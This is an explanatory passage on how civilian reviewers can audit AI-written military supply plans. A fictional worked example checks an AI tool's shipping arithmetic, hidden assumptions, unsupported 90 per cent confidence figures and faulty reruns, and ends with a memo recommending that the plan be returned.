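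An organisation should also test how well the civilians judge the critic's claims. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos first on their own and then with an AI system's scores. The researchers had changed some of those scores by at least two points to see whether the experts would notice. An organisation could slip false criticisms into an AI critic's report and count how many the civilians accept. It should also compare civilians who have the critic with civilians who work alone, since a critic that finds many faults may not improve their final judgement.

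*EduPanel* left out errors that the experts could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. That was fair to the experts, but a test of plan reviewers should include errors that can be recognised only with knowledge from outside the plan, such as choosing an infrared weapon for a cloudy day. The organisation needs to know how often reviewers miss such errors.

Planted faults are also limited to what the officers planting them can imagine. A critic could find every misplaced decimal point and still not detect that the plan omits a country nobody had thought of. To make the test more realistic, the officers could include some faults that experienced staffs have corrected in AI-written drafts, such as the wrong travel times at Fort Polk. Unpublished drafts would be best, since the critic may have been trained on published ones.

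## What would a civilian audit of an AI-written plan look like?

In the invented example below, three civilians (an accountant, a retired diplomat and a geography teacher) audit an AI planning tool's plan for supplying an allied island. They have the plan, the prompt, access to the tool and the phone number of an army port officer. The island, the tool's output and the officer's replies are fictional, but the ships, ports and governments used for comparison are real.

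### The plan and its arithmetic

The prompt asked for a way to deliver 6,000 tonnes within ten days. The tool returned this text, in which the auditors have put "will" and "must" in bold:

> Four cargo ships **will** carry food, fuel and medicine to the island, which needs 6,000 tonnes within ten days. Each ship holds 600 tonnes and starts with a full load at a port in the neutral country. The crossing is 720 nautical miles and takes two days at 15 knots. Each ship **will** make three deliveries, for a total of 7,200 tonnes. The neutral country **will** keep its port open to the ships. The ships **must** sail without an escort, because the navy needs its frigates elsewhere. Dockers on the island **will** unload the cargo at the main quay.

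The accountant first checks the numbers, which she can do without knowing anything about ships. At 15 knots, 720 nautical miles does take 48 hours, and four ships each making three deliveries of 600 tonnes do carry 7,200 tonnes. That is 1,200 tonnes more than the island needs, but each ship accounts for 1,800. If one breaks down before the first sailing, the other three deliver 5,400 tonnes, which leaves the island 600 short.

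She then adds up the days and finds that three deliveries require five crossings, three out and two back, which take exactly ten days. The plan therefore leaves no time to unload or reload a ship. The accountant can see that this is wrong, but she doesn't know how long the work takes. If reloading takes one day, each ship makes its second delivery at the end of day seven and can't arrive with its third until day twelve. The four ships then deliver only 4,800 tonnes by the deadline. A reader who checked the multiplication but didn't know or ask about port work could easily miss this.

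The ships' size is realistic. The U.S. Navy's public fact sheet, *Expeditionary Fast Transport (EPF)* (2026), describes a ship designed to carry 600 short tons for 1,200 nautical miles at 35 knots. A short ton is about 907 kilograms, so that is 544 metric tonnes, the figure in the builder's sheet, Austal USA's *The Expeditionary Fast Transport (EPF)* (2025). If a planning tool copied the 600 and dropped the word "short", the first version of this plan would deliver 6,528 tonnes instead of 7,200. A civilian can catch that error by asking what unit the 600 is in. The Navy's newest ships of this type carry only 330 short tons, so it also helps to ask for each ship's name and capacity.

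Published figures can also be too optimistic. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that the ship could carry its full load only 858 nautical miles, at 31 knots. The Navy's fact sheet still lists the design figures more than a decade later, and a civilian looking up the ship might well find those first.

### Six load-bearing assumptions

The auditors take the five sentences marked in bold one at a time. "Four cargo ships will carry food" is an order. "The neutral country will keep its port open" is a forecast about a government the commander does not control. "Each ship will make three deliveries" sounds like an order, but the captains can obey it only if their engines keep running and somebody reloads the ships instantly, so it contains two assumptions. Sailing without an escort assumes the enemy will leave the ships alone. The sentence about the dockers assumes the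 island's port can handle the cargo.

Searching the plan for "will" and "must" does not reveal its assumption about the weather. The geography teacher finds that assumption in the sentence about the crossing by asking whether the ships could keep up 15 knots in a storm.

For each of the six, the auditors suppose the opposite and find that the plan would need a significant change. They then fill in a table:

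| Assumption | What could break it | Who can judge it | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neutral country keeps its port open for ten days | The enemy threatens it with reprisals | The diplomat, with advice from the embassy | Port officials hold up one ship's papers | Store a second cargo at a home port |
| All four ships stay in service | An engine or generator fails | A marine engineer; the accountant can work out the effect | A ship reports a fault before sailing | Charter a spare ship |
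| Reloading takes no time | Ordinary port work | The port officer | A rehearsal takes longer than the plan allows | Add ships or extend the deadline |
| The weather allows 15 knots | A storm | A ship's captain and a forecaster | A forecast of waves above 2.5 metres | Load the most urgent supplies first |
| The enemy leaves the ships alone | A mine, a missile or a boarding party | A naval intelligence officer | The enemy stops a merchant ship | Keep a frigate within a day's sailing |
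| The island's port can handle the cargo | A broken crane or too few lorries | The port officer | Cargo from the first delivery is still on the quay two days later | Send lorries and forklifts on the first ship |

The civilians can fill in most of the second column themselves, but they need other people for much of the third. They can also suggest a hedge that requires another frigate, for example, but only the navy can say whether one is available.

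### Will the neutral country keep its port open?

The diplomat starts with past cases. The RAND study *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016) examined 1,126 formal US requests to use other countries' territory or airspace for particular operations between 1945 and 2013. Governments granted 90 per cent, restricted 5 per cent and refused 5 per cent. They granted nearly every request for humanitarian aid, but only 77 per cent of those for major combat operations and 54 per cent of those for limited punitive strikes. The study attributes the low figure for strikes to fear of retaliation, because a limited strike would leave the enemy largely intact.

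The neutral country's answer may therefore depend on whether it sees the ships as relief for civilians or as support for a garrison. The diplomat asks who will use the fuel, because that isn't in the plan.

She treats 90 per cent as a starting point and expects the true figure to be lower. The study leaves out requests that US officials never formally made because they expected a refusal. In 2026, for example, US officials asked informally about basing bombers in Spain. Spain told them it could not support an operation against Iran without an international mandate, and the officials dropped the idea before making a formal request, according to Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations*.

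A government can also change its mind during an operation. When the United States intervened in Lebanon in 1958, Greece first allowed US forces to cross its territory and airspace, then withdrew permission, then let US aircraft use its bases within set limits. The supply ships must return to the neutral port for every new load, so permission on the first day is not enough. Blankenship, Preble and colleagues note in *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?* that hosts can always limit access, and that arrangements last longer where the host wants US forces for its own security than where it wants aid or favours. The diplomat therefore also asks what the neutral country was promised in return. She rates the assumption "caveated" on the British scale.

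### The chance that all six hold

The auditors ask the tool how likely each assumption is to hold, and it answers 90 per cent every time. If the six were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be:

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

On the tool's figures, the staff has only a 53 per cent chance of carrying out the plan as written. To have a 90 per cent chance overall, each assumption would need to be about 98 per cent likely to hold. People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen because they start from the chance of a single event, here 90 per cent, and don't lower it enough. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, connects this tendency with over-optimism about finishing projects on time.

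The 90 per cent figures also need evidence. *Joint High Speed Vessel (JHSV) Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation (FOT&E) Report* (Gilmore, 2015) covers the Navy's fast transport under its earlier name. The ship's availability, the share of time outside planned maintenance when it was fit for use, fell from 98 to 87 per cent when testers added data from longer voyages. If the four ships broke down independently, all of them would be fit at a given moment 92 per cent of the time at the higher availability and 57 per cent at the lower. The tool's estimate for the ships would be reasonable on the early data but far too high on the later data.

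The assumptions are unlikely to be independent. A storm would slow all four ships and could stop work at the quay. According to Gilmore, the fast transport must slow to 5 knots when waves exceed 2.5 metres and can only hold its position when they exceed 4 metres. At 5 knots, the crossing would take six days instead of two. An attack could also make several assumptions false at once, by sinking a ship and frightening the neutral country into closing its port.

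If each of the six assumptions has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is between 40 per cent, if no two ever fail together, and 90 per cent, if they always fail together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack that breaks three of them: the enemy's restraint, the four ships' availability and access to the port. If each assumption still has a 10 per cent chance of failing overall, and the other causes of failure are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 59 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if all six assumptions were independent. But the chance of losing those three together rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. A spare ship is a good hedge against an engine failure, but is not much use if the port has closed too.

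### A short premortem

The geography teacher announces that it is the eleventh day and only 3,000 tonnes have reached the island. Everyone writes alone for five minutes, and then they read out their reasons:

- The accountant writes that all four ships arrived together and some had to wait for a place at the quay.
- The diplomat writes that dockers in the neutral country refused to load supplies for somebody else's war.
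- The teacher writes that the food arrived but the medicine was still waiting for the third trip.

They trace each reason back to a decision in the plan, as the UK Ministry of Defence recommends. The ships arrive together because they all leave together. A dispute at one port can stop the operation because the plan uses only that port. The medicine comes last because nobody decided what to load first. Putting it on the first ships would cost almost nothing, so they include that in the memo. They ask the port officer how many ships can unload at once.

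### Closing the port and running the tool again

The auditors next change one sentence in the prompt so that the neutral country closes its port after the first sailing instead of keeping it open. Before they run the tool, the accountant works out what should happen. The nearest home port is four days from the island, so a ship that delivers its first cargo at the end of day two can't reach the home port before the end of day six, and can't be back before the end of day ten even if reloading takes no time. It would arrive just as the deadline expired, with no time to unload. The island should therefore receive only 2,400 tonnes.

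The tool writes 30 plans for each version of the prompt. With the port open, all 30 plans call for delivering 7,200 tonnes. With it closed, 21 call for 2,400 tonnes and for more ships from the home port. The other nine still call for 7,200, although the ships have nowhere nearby to reload. The auditors add the extra ships to their list of possible hedges and report the nine bad plans to the staff as a fault in the tool. They can't use the reruns to judge whether the port will close.

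They also notice that all 60 plans rely on unloading at the island's main quay, even when the loading port changes. None includes instructions for what to do if the quay is damaged.

### Questions for the port officer

The auditors send four questions with the relevant lines of the plan, so the officer doesn't have to read the whole audit. His replies are brief:

| Question | The port officer's reply |
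|---|---|
| How long does it take to reload 600 tonnes? | A day, if the cargo is ready on the quay and the crew has rehearsed |
| How long does it take to unload, and how many ships can unload at once? | A day for each ship, with room for two at a time |
| Can the island's lorries keep up? | Yes, at up to 1,200 tonnes a day |
| Can the ships get back without refuelling at the island? | Yes, at 15 knots |

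Unloading a ship this size in a day is plausible, but only with preparation. Martinez (2025), in *Blount Island Marines Achieve Rapid Offload, Boosting Global Readiness*, describes how nearly 70 people in Florida unloaded a cargo ship almost 300 metres long in under 12 hours, a job that usually takes several days. They had rehearsed, and much of the cargo was vehicles that could drive down a ramp. Containers can be slower. When DOT&E's testers tried to load one onto the fast transport, they spent five hours connecting it to the ship's loading trailer and failed to get it aboard.

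The question about lorries matters because a port's slowest stage limits how much cargo it can handle. *Army Terminal Operations*, a US Army training text, sets a port's capacity at the lowest of five figures, for receiving ships, unloading them, transferring cargo, storing it and clearing it from the port. If the island could unload 1,200 tonnes a day but clear only 600, it could handle at most 4,800 tonnes between the end of day two and the end of day ten, and extra ships would just wait longer.

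With the officer's figures, the accountant can rebuild the timetable:

| Step | Ships 1 and 2 | Ships 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the island | End of day 2 | End of day 2 |
| Unload | Day 3 | Day 4 |
| Return to the neutral port | End of day 5 | End of day 6 |
| Reload | Day 6 | Day 7 |
| Reach the island again | End of day 8 | End of day 9 |
| Unload | Day 9 | Day 10 |

The four ships deliver 4,800 tonnes, and the last cargo comes ashore on the final day. Two more ships would add only one load each, because their second cargoes would arrive at the end of day ten, too late to unload. Six ships would deliver exactly 6,000 tonnes if nothing went wrong. Seven would deliver 6,600, or 6,000 if one never sailed. With only four ships, the commander needs fifteen days.

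The officer supplied the facts that the civilians lacked, and they did the rest of the audit using a calendar. His answers could be wrong, so the memo names him as the source.

### The decision memo

The commander can approve the plan, approve it with conditions or return it. Simple approval would suit a plan whose remaining faults do not threaten its purpose. If three more ships were standing by, he could approve this one on condition that the staff added them and corrected the timetable. But nobody has found any more ships, and the four in the plan cannot do the job in time. The auditors write:

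> We recommend returning the plan. It promises 7,200 tonnes in ten days but allows no time in port. Using the port officer's loading and unloading times, four ships would deliver 4,800 tonnes, which is 1,200 too few. The staff should find seven ships or ask whether the island can wait fifteen days. Seven ships would still deliver 6,000 tonnes if one never sailed. Neither option leaves time for a storm. Before the first sailing, the staff should obtain the neutral country's written consent for the whole operation, store a second cargo at a home port, and load the medicine on the first ships. A naval officer needs to decide whether the ships can sail without an escort, because we could not judge that. We checked the distances, totals and dates, but did not inspect the ships or either port. The tool's 90 per cent estimates have no evidence behind them, and nobody should use them to decide whether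 to sail.

If the commander sends the plan forward anyway, the memo at least records what he knew. He may have good reasons, such as a promise of air deliveries that the auditors have not heard about.

The audit would still miss things. The civilians don't have secret intelligence, so they wouldn't know if the enemy had already laid mines outside the island's harbour. They accepted the figure of 6,000 tonnes from the prompt and never asked who calculated it or how many people it was meant to feed. They asked the port officer how long it takes to load 600 tonnes, but not whether 600 tonnes of this cargo would fit. Boxes of medicine and food can fill a ship's hold before they reach its weight limit. If each ship had room for only 400 tonnes, even the seven ships in the memo would deliver just 4,400 tonnes. The port officer might have spotted this, but he answered only the four questions he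 was sent.
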